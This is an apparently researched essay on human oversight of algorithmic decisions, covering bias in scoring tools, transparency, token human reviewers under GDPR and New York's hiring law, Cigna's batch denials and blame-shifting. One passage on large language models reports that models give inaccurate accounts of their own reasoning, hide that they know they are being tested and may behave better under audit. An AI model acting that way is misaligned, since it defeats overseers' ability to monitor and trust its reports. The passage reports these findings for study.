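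Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. A doctor who sees one patient's score cannot easily tell that patients of another race with the same score tend to be sicker, because the pattern appears only across thousands of records.

Language models used in hiring have biases that are harder to predict. When given job advertisements, some models have recommended women less often for male-dominated occupations and more often for those associated with women. A speaker's voice can also push models that take spoken input towards gender stereotypes, which is a particular concern when AI conducts interviews.

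*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found bias in the opposite direction. When prompts included realistic details such as a company's name and culture, leading models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures are out of date. But employers cannot assume that a model that passed a simple test will be fair with their own job descriptions.

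The strongest evidence that people can reduce an algorithm's disparities comes from Allegheny County, where call workers had also resisted the child-welfare tool's faulty scores. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions about which reports to investigate. Following the algorithm alone would have made the investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

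In interviews, workers described looking at a family's whole situation and adjusting for things the algorithm could not account for. For example, a score based on public records may overstate the risk to a poor family because the family has had more contact with public services. Supporters of human oversight hope for this kind of correction, and these workers had the time and information to make it.

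However, a smaller gap does not by itself prove better judgement. If workers had tossed a coin in half of all cases instead of using the algorithm, the gap would also have halved, to 10 points. The interviews suggest that workers decided much better than a coin toss would, but their effect on accuracy was less clear than their effect on the gap.

### Why algorithms are easier to correct, and when correction fails

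The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the health study, argues in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) that correcting bias takes much less effort in an algorithm than in people. In an earlier experiment, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious CVs and found that those with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with typically Black names. That finding did not provide a way to change the minds of thousands of hiring managers. After the health study, the researchers and the software's developer reduced the algorithm's bias by 84% by having it predict a combination of health and cost.

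A developer can run a revised algorithm on old cases and measure the new disparity before anybody uses it. Once the revision works, every office can install it. An employer has to correct its recruiters one at a time, and in the interview experiment, 131 recruiters evaluated applicants for a single firm. The employer cannot rerun last year's interviews to see whether the training worked. Access to a model can also make discrimination easier to detect.

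These advantages disappear if nobody with control over the algorithm wants to fix it. The health software's developer cooperated, but a company may have little reason to investigate a bias that costs it nothing. Some corrections also require access that customers lack. Karvonen and Marks found that telling models not to discriminate often failed under realistic conditions. Altering the models' internal representations of race and gender worked much better, usually reducing the bias to below 1%, but an employer that rents a model over the internet normally cannot do this.

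Correction also fails when there is no good measure of what the algorithm should predict. The health researchers could use records of patients' illnesses in place of costs, but courts have no such substitute for rearrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a retrained risk score can reproduce that difference.

People may also disagree about what a corrected algorithm should do. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. A tool flags 50 people in group A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who will reoffend. But it also flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when groups reoffend at different rates,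 an imperfect tool cannot in general make all of these measures equal across groups at once. Better engineering cannot settle which measure matters most, and giving the decision to a judge does not avoid the conflict, because the judge's decisions have error rates too.

A biased algorithm that no one corrects can do more damage than one biased person. If a prejudiced loan officer turns down a firm, it can try another bank, where the officer may be fairer. But if every bank uses the same software, the firm will get the same answer everywhere.

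## Whether human reasons are more transparent than a model's

Bias is easier to find, and therefore to correct, when outsiders can see how decisions are made. Many people assume that human decision-makers are more transparent than models because a judge or loan officer can explain a decision in words, while a neural network only outputs a number. Whether they are right depends on what "transparent" means.

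### Four kinds of transparency

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. The applicant might want to know any of four things.

| Kind of transparency | What it would tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Process | How the facts in the application led to the refusal |
| Reasons | What grounds the bank gives for refusing |
| Testing | Whether the bank would have decided differently if one fact had been different |
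| Records | How often the bank refuses similar people, and people from each group |

A decision-maker can offer one kind of transparency without the others. A judge can write forty pages of reasons without revealing what decided the case. A large neural network may be too complicated for anyone to understand, but anyone with access to it can test it on thousands of altered applications. A bank can publish its refusal rates by race without telling any applicant why it turned them down.

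A simple points score can offer all four. With the Public Safety Assessment, the score tested in Wisconsin, a defence lawyer can add up a client's points by hand and see what raised the total. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most criminal risk tools now in use rely on similar, older statistical methods, and they could find only one advanced machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. In most courts, then, the alternative to a judge's private reasoning is a fairly simple calculation.

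Trade secrecy can hide even a simple formula. The company that sells COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works, and outsiders who tried to reconstruct it concluded that it roughly adds up weighted factors. A legislature could require the company to publish the formula, but no law could reveal how a judge's brain reaches a decision.

### How well people explain their own decisions

The best-known evidence that people misreport their own reasons is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

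*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar result from research on bystanders. People were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The researchers asked participants about this in every way they could think of, but they kept insisting that the others had made no difference.

People will also defend choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons anyway, some based on details that only the rejected face had.

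*Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, published in Behavioral Scientist, describes a more extreme case. Surgeons had separated the two halves of an epilepsy patient's brain. Researchers showed a picture of a chicken claw to the half that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel, presumably because of the snow. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The case shows that someone can sincerely invent a reason, but because few people have had this operation, it doesn't show how often people do so.

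Judges' accounts of weighing many factors also fit poorly with what they do, even though judges are trained, decide serious matters and have a duty to give reasons. In the 1970s, Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni found that judges gave weight to a defendant's ties to the area when working on written cases, but in real hearings they set bail mostly by following the prosecutor's recommendation. Mandeep Dhami's 2003 study of observed bail decisions in two London courts found that a rule checking at most three things, such as whether the prosecution had opposed bail, predicted the decisions better than a model that weighed many factors. In American trademark cases, where judges work through long lists of factors in writing, Barton Beebe found in 2006 that a few factors decided most outcomes and that judges tended to make their findings on the other factors match.

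These studies do not prove that the judges ignored everything else. A prosecutor who recommends high bail has usually read the defendant's record, so a judge who follows the recommendation indirectly uses the record. But the judge's stated reasons would mislead a defendant about what to argue next time.

Listeners are not good at spotting empty reasons either. Kleinberg and colleagues recount an experiment in which somebody asked to go first at a photocopier. When the person gave no reason, 60% of people agreed, compared with 94% when the person said they were in a rush and 93% when they said they had to make copies, which explains nothing. The empty reason stopped working when the person had 20 pages to copy instead of five, so people do pay more attention when a request means a longer wait.

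Even so, a reason can be useful without accurately describing how the person reached the decision. If a loan officer writes that an applicant's income is too low, the applicant can produce a payslip showing that it is not. An appeal court can check whether a judge's reasons support the decision in law, whatever motivated the judge. However, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) points out that appeal courts are reluctant to disturb a trial judge's discretion or view of whether a witness was honest, which are the parts of a decision most open to hidden influences.

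### Detecting discrimination by rerunning the decision

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person, because investigators can experiment on the algorithm and examine how its developers built it. They accept, though, that nobody can work out what a complex algorithm will do by reading its code.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's loan model approves applicants whose predicted risk of default is below 10%. One of its inputs is whether the applicant belongs to group A or group B. The model predicts an 11% risk for an applicant from group B and refuses the loan. An auditor changes B to A, leaves everything else the same and runs the model again. This time it predicts a 9% risk and approves the loan, so the applicant's group changed the decision in this case. The auditor can repeat the test on 10,000 stored applications and identify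 every applicant whose decision changes.

There is no good equivalent for a loan officer. The auditor could ask whether the officer would have approved the same person from group A, but the officer might lie or not know. The auditor could present the same file again with only the group changed, but the officer might remember the file or suspect a test. Even an officer who suspected nothing might decide differently the second time because of noise.

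The auditor could instead send the officer many fictitious files. Suppose the officer approves 60% of borderline files from group A and 55% of otherwise identical ones from group B. The auditor would need to send that officer about 1,500 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers usually spread such files across many employers or lenders, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with their CVs. That can prove discrimination in a market, but not that a particular manager discriminated against a particular applicant.

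American courts have treated this gap in the evidence as decisive. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented statistics showing that Georgia imposed the death penalty more often when the defendant was Black and the victim white. The Supreme Court rejected his challenge because the statistics did not prove discrimination in his case. Real employment records often contain even less information. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a firm that has hired ten people for a job in five years and can cite 20 relevant qualifications. This makes it impossible to find two applicants who differ only by group.

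Changing the applicant's group is only a first test. If the bank's model has no input for group, its output will not change, but the model may still use postcode as a proxy (a stand-in for group) because the two are closely related. Changing the postcode as well does not fully solve this, because postcode may also help predict risk itself. The auditor then has to study how the bank built the model.

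Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", an algorithm that scores each applicant, from the "trainer", the algorithm that produces the screener from past data. If the bank has kept the training data and a record of the outcome it set the trainer to predict, the auditor can retrain the screener without postcodes and see who gains. The auditor can also train a better model on the same data to check whether the bank deliberately settled for a poor one that hurt one group.

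The stated objective may also cause the problem. An employer could tell the trainer to predict how many hours data-entry staff spend at their desks instead of how much data they enter, which would penalise women if they do more of the work at home. If it told the trainer to predict whom managers would have hired, the screener would copy the managers' prejudices. A court can examine an algorithm's objective because it is written down, whereas a manager who wanted "good workers" may never have decided what that meant.

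This argument depends on the organisation storing the model, its training data and its objective, and letting an investigator use them. Many organisations do not meet these conditions, which Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require. They warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect than it is now. Search engines and online advertising systems update so often that their operators may be unable to reconstruct the version that made a given decision.

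### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard, because people are also poor at explaining their own decisions. They mainly object to the demand that a system's inner workings be open to inspection, since judges are not asked to disclose the neural activity behind their rulings. A committee of Britain's House of Lords made such a demand in 2018, when it said it was unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions.

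Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between levels of explanation. A physical explanation of a chess computer describes its circuits, a design explanation describes its program, and an "intentional" explanation describes its reasons for a move, such as wanting to avoid losing its queen. People explain one another's decisions at the intentional level, through beliefs and goals. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should be explained in a similar way, by describing which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer that driving less at night would have qualified them for the lowest price.

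In their view, the standard should depend on how much is at stake, whether a person or an AI makes the decision. They allow one exception. If AI could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, stricter rules for AI might be justified to make sure it did.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument, which it reduces to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If two hospitals have equally poor hygiene, that is no reason to stop either from improving, particularly if one of them can do so cheaply.

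The main philosophical argument for holding software to a higher standard of explanation than people is that engineers can usually get design explanations, which describe how the software works, and act on them. Neuroscience cannot yet provide such explanations for most human decisions. In 2018, a Boeing 737 Max operated by Lion Air crashed and killed all 189 people on board after its control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. An intentional explanation would be that the software "believed" the nose was too high. That is accurate but useless to an engineer, who needs to know that the software relied on a single sensor and that the sensor was faulty. Designers also choose how software works, so they are more responsible for its mistakes than anyone is for the wiring of a judge's brain.

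Another argument is that the outputs of some neural networks have no intentional explanation, meaning one in terms of beliefs and goals. An image classifier may depend on a combination of pixel values that matches no concept a person has. A second program can produce a simpler description of what the classifier does, but the description may be wrong in just the cases that matter. But a machine has no right to privacy, so inspecting it in detail does not wrong it as inspecting a person's thoughts might wrong the person.

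Much of the dispute arises because the two sides have different audiences in mind. Someone refused insurance mainly needs to know what to change or challenge, and a short explanation like the one about driving at night may be enough. An investigator looking for a fault needs much more detail. Muralidharan and Savulescu also distinguish openness from its purposes. They argue that something other than access to an algorithm's inner workings would do more for fairness and for people's ability to contest decisions.

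Experiments suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The Psychologist reports researchers' view that people only imagine they understand human decisions, and that holding more accurate algorithms to a higher standard could harm society. This is a good objection to banning an accurate system because nobody can fully explain it, if that leaves a less accurate person in charge, but a weak one to making a company keep records and allow tests, which does not require a less accurate system.

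### Large language models

The transparency objection is stronger for large language models than for simple scores, because nobody can read a language model's calculations as a list of factors. Its written explanations are fluent but can be as unreliable as human ones. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

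Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can be incomplete too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As models improve, their written reasoning may reveal less about how they reach their answers.

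Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, once hoped to get around this by explaining the networks completely. Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025.

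Partial methods have made more progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal numbers in words, and a third copy to reconstruct the numbers from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the numbers. Used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions can be wrong because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not accurate wording, so the researchers checked these cases by other means.

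Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis, and understanding each neuron would not by itself explain how billions of them produced one decision about a loan.

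A bank that used a language model could still run it on altered applications, as Karvonen and Marks did with job candidates. A language model is harder to test than a points score, though. It may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to run each version of an application several times, and its supplier may replace it before the audit is finished. It might also behave better when an application looks like a test, as a loan officer might if he suspected one. But an auditor can run a fixed version of the model thousands of times on realistic files, with no memory of earlier files carried into the next run, which is impossible with a loan officer.

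### What a required human decision changes

A rule that gives the loan officer the final say improves transparency mainly because the applicant has someone to question. The officer can answer follow-up questions, explain how the bank's policy applies and mention private information that no model had, such as what an employer said by phone. The applicant can then dispute that information. These benefits depend on the officer having considered the case, because an officer who simply approved the model's output can only guess why the model produced it.

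Requiring an officer to decide makes the process less transparent and the final decision harder to test. An auditor can still rerun the model, but this shows only how the model's recommendation would change, and the officer may treat the same recommendation differently for different people. A person who knows the published formula can no longer use it to predict the result. Adding an officer may also release the bank from legal duties to disclose how its model works.

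Requiring a human decision need not make records worse. Kleinberg and colleagues note that, with proper regulation, investigators can see exactly where people overrode an algorithm. If a bank stores every recommendation alongside the final decision, an auditor can compare overrides across groups. These records can show that a loan officer approves more of one group's applications when the algorithm recommended rejecting them, but not whether the officer would have approved a particular applicant from the other group.

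Whether an officer makes decisions more transparent therefore depends on what the officer replaces. If it was a published points score, applicants lose a rule they could check for themselves and get an explanation that may be inaccurate. But an officer who has to give reasons is probably more transparent than a secret commercial model whose owner keeps no records and allows no tests.

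## How a nominal human decision-maker weakens accountability

A loan officer who approves whatever a model recommends adds nothing to the decision but can change the bank's legal duties. Many laws require notice, an audit or an explanation only when a system makes the decision alone or is the main factor in it. An organisation can escape these duties by having an employee approve each result, and the person affected may then learn less than if the system had decided alone.

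### How the duties fall away

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that a lender whose refusals fall under the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions must tell applicants about the automation and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency had to explain how it had actually used her data, and that providing only a formula was not enough.

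Suppose a lender hires someone to approve each refusal. The lender is the first to judge whether its decisions are still "solely" automated, and it has an interest in concluding that they are not. It then stops sending the notices and explanations. The applicant gets a letter with a person's name on it, has no reason to suspect that a model decided, and so does not complain. Without a complaint, the regulator is unlikely to ask what the employee did.

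| What an applicant can demand under the GDPR | Model refuses alone | Employee's approval counts as a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of their personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of the automation and an account of its logic | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Human review and a chance to contest the result | Usually | No |

Much automated decision-making only supplements human judgement, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) concludes that such systems appear to escape the restriction on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators reject the most literal reading of "solely", and their 2018 guidance, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture". Applying that standard depends on finding out what the employee really did, which the Uber drivers managed only by going to court.

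### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021). An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, and must publish a summary. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

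The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the city's example, a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, for a ratio of about 0.84. Local Law 144 does not prohibit any ratio, but under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign.

A city rule that took effect in July 2023 narrowed "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties. An employer that bases its ranking 40% on the software's score, 30% on the CV and 30% on an interview needs an audit. One that weights the three equally does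 not, because the score no longer has the most weight.

The official weights can also hide how much influence the software has. Suppose the software's score counts for 30%, and a recruiter's marks for the CV and the interview count for 35% each. If the scores range from 0 to 100 but the recruiter always gives marks between 70 and 75, the score can separate two applicants by up to 30 points, and the recruiter's two marks together by at most 3.5. The software then largely determines the ranking, although it has the lowest official weight and falls outside the rule.

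In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. The team found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and some may have sent their notices by email. Employers also judge for themselves whether their tool meets the definition, and some may have decided that theirs did not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer owed one. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not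 represent employers of low-paid workers.

Some employers told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that does not exempt an employer from Local Law 144. As far as Wright and colleagues could tell, no vendor then sold a tool that removed all human discretion from hiring. The law's effect therefore depended almost entirely on how employers interpreted "substantially assist".

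Employers had another reason not to publish their audits, since a bad result could help someone sue them for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The use of human recruiters therefore only partly explains why employers didn't publish audits, and nobody outside these firms can say how much it explains.

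Published audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all 44 reports they could find by early November 2024, which covered 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

After an audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

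The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could show what a recruiter sees and how they use a score, which a published audit cannot. By November 2026, the department had more money and staff and was paying particular attention to algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

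### Signing denials at Cigna and rulings in Nevada

Many American states expect a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. A system called PxDx flagged claims for tests and treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed denials for the flagged claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

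Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review denied nobody care because it came after treatment. This response did not address the complaint about the doctors. A patient could still receive a bill and be left with the impression that a doctor had considered the case. A letter explaining that a computer had found a mismatch between two codes would have been more useful, because the patient could have asked the clinic to check them.

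Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals raises the same concern at a slower pace. Gizmodo reported in September 2024 that the state had hired Google to build a system that would read transcripts of appeal hearings and draft the rulings. A human referee would check each draft. Officials expected some rulings to take as little as five minutes to write, down from several hours.

The director of the state's employment department, Christopher Sewell, said that a human would review every ruling before it went out and that faster decisions would help claimants. Speed matters to people waiting for money to live on. But Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which helps claimants, said the time savings would appear only if the review was cursory. The report described a plan, so it cannot show how carefully referees later checked the drafts.

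A missed error would be hard to correct later, because courts that hear further appeals generally accept the referee's findings of fact. If the system invented a statement and the referee signed it, the court would treat it as a finding the referee had made after hearing the evidence.

### How courts and legislators have responded

The most important European ruling concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline but kept the details secret, arguing that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on types of human involvement, cites the ruling for this point.

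The court wanted to close a gap in which neither company had to explain anything. The lender had made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, had not formally made the decision. After the ruling, whether the score itself counts as an automated decision depends on how much it influenced the result, even if an employee at the lender signed off. That influence was fairly clear in this case, because the referring German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. It would be harder to establish for a lender that sometimes departs from the score.

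The ruling still stands, and the EU's pending amendment to Article 22 would leave the word "solely" in place.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they judge whether human involvement is "meaningful", and it lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a formal human presence may still be enough to avoid the safeguards on solely automated decisions. It considers systems that warn the reviewer only about uncertain predictions. Suppose such a system flags 100 of 1,000 benefit claims, and the official studies those 100 but approves the other 900 results without thinking. Those 900 decisions may in substance be solely automated, even though the official signed them.

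California's privacy agency has written the most detailed definition of the three. Its rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on notice, access and opting out. These duties apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. A business avoids them only if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

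A Cigna-style review of 1.2 seconds would clearly fail this test. But the agency considerably narrowed its draft in 2025 after business groups objected, dropping wording that also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. As in New York, the business itself first judges whether its reviewers meet the definition.

### Who takes the blame

A nominal reviewer can also change who takes the blame when a decision goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it. After the Tempe crash, for example, investigators criticised Uber's safety management at length, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

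Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong about 96% of the time, and researchers had found that such software was less accurate on Black faces. The department's leaders had chosen to use it anyway, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

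The officers bore some blame, since Green notes that the match was clearly incorrect. But disciplining them did nothing to prevent another false match. Detroit changed the procedure in 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit by agreeing that police would not arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone and would need independent evidence before putting a match in a photo line-up.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a way to work out how much control a reviewer has. They treat the system as a computer program that sometimes stops to ask a person a question. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and the option to halt everything does not count. They distinguish three arrangements by the number of real questions, and illustrate them with a route planner.

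| Arrangement | Real questions | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Driver picks from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one | Driver and planner work out the trip together |

Someone who can only stop the process has little influence over what it produces, so it makes little sense to hold them responsible for the quality of the result. Chiodo and colleagues also list five sources of failure, and only one is the reviewer's shortcomings, such as tiredness or lack of courage. The others are the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An employer that gives a reviewer two seconds per case has created a workflow failure, even if the reviewer's mistake looks like carelessness.

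Chiodo and colleagues argue that more human involvement makes a result easier to explain, because each real question reveals something about what the system is doing. But it also makes responsibility harder to assign, because the person's answers and the system's calculations have shaped each other. Their classification is also limited because it describes what a reviewer is able to change, so a loan officer who could choose freely but always clicks "approve" still counts as taking an endpoint action.

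### False security and token humans

Green argues that human oversight rules fail to catch errors and also give lawmakers and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems that should not have been approved. Vendors and agencies can promote an algorithm as better than people, then, when someone questions it, say that a person makes the decision. Austria's employment service, for instance, promoted the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion".

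Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and it serves no purpose if it may only accompany sentences that judges would have chosen anyway. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but it relied on judges to deal with them instead of requiring a better tool.

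*Loomis* is good evidence that a promise of human discretion can lead a court to accept a doubtful system. It is harder to show that this happens generally. Green surveyed policies and the arguments for them, but did not measure how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if human oversight had not been available. Oversight also sometimes helps, as when Allegheny County's call workers resisted faulty scores.

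Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers keep making this mistake because they fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who worries that a machine lacks judgement adds a person to supply it and expects the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call the resulting policy "slap a human in it". But the combination has problems of its own, including the inattention and poorly chosen overrides described earlier.

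They also show that the law unintentionally encourages organisations to use token humans. An organisation may add a person to qualify for lighter regulation, to affect who is liable, or to shield its decisions from challenge. American rules on medical software create the first incentive. Since 2016, some programs that advise doctors have been exempt from regulation as medical devices if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. Developers can get this exemption even if doctors never do the review that justifies it.

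Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state why a person is involved in a decision and then regulate the person and the machine as one system, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. A reviewer meant to catch errors needs time and information, while one meant to hear complaints needs to be reachable and able to act on them.

### Whether better drafting would help

Defenders of human-decision rules can reply that most of these failures come from poor drafting. A legislature could remove the incentive to add token human reviewers by basing duties on how a decision affects people, regardless of how the organisation reached it. American lenders already have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model decided, so adding an employee to approve refusals would not exempt them from that rule. California's civil rights regulator took a similar approach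 in employment rules that took effect in October 2025, which cover systems that only "facilitate" a human decision.

Broad rules can cover too much, because almost every office decision now involves some software. New York's council excluded spreadsheets and calculators for this reason. If a law keeps a threshold of meaningful human involvement, regulators need tests that an organisation cannot pass with paperwork alone.

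How often reviewers disagree with the system is a poor test of whether they are really making the decisions. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. But even a perfect reviewer rarely overrides a reliable system, and a firm that pushed its staff to disagree more often would mostly get bad overrides.

Regulators could learn more by checking whether the reviewer had time to read the file, saw evidence other than the score, and faced extra work or a reprimand for overriding the system. They could also insert wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewer caught, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. A review that caught 14 out of 100 wrong recommendations would be hard to call meaningful, even if the reviewer's job description looked good.

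The burden of proof matters as much as the test. Uber lost to three of its drivers because it had to prove meaningful human intervention and could not. The drivers did not have to prove its absence, and could hardly have done so without Uber's internal records. Under New York's law, by contrast, outsiders have nothing to challenge if an employer stays silent.

Better-drafted rules can restore notice and explanations, because neither depends on how well the reviewer performs, but they cannot stop the reviewer from overriding the system in the wrong cases. A firm could therefore make worse decisions than its software would have made alone and still pass every test of meaningful involvement that doesn't measure results.

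## Safety on roads and in the air

Crashes are easier to count than wrongly refused loans, so vehicles provide some of the clearest evidence on whether putting a person in charge improves safety. In October 2026, Minneapolis came close to requiring a person in every driverless taxi.

### The Minneapolis ordinance

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began testing in the Minneapolis area in November 2025. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ordinance that four city council members proposed in response. It would have required a licensed driver to sit in each car as a "safety monitor", with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and to be paid at least the minimum wage. Waymo had fewer than ten cars in the area, all with drivers, and carried no customers. The ordinance would have taken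 effect in October 2027, so it mainly concerned what kind of service could open later.

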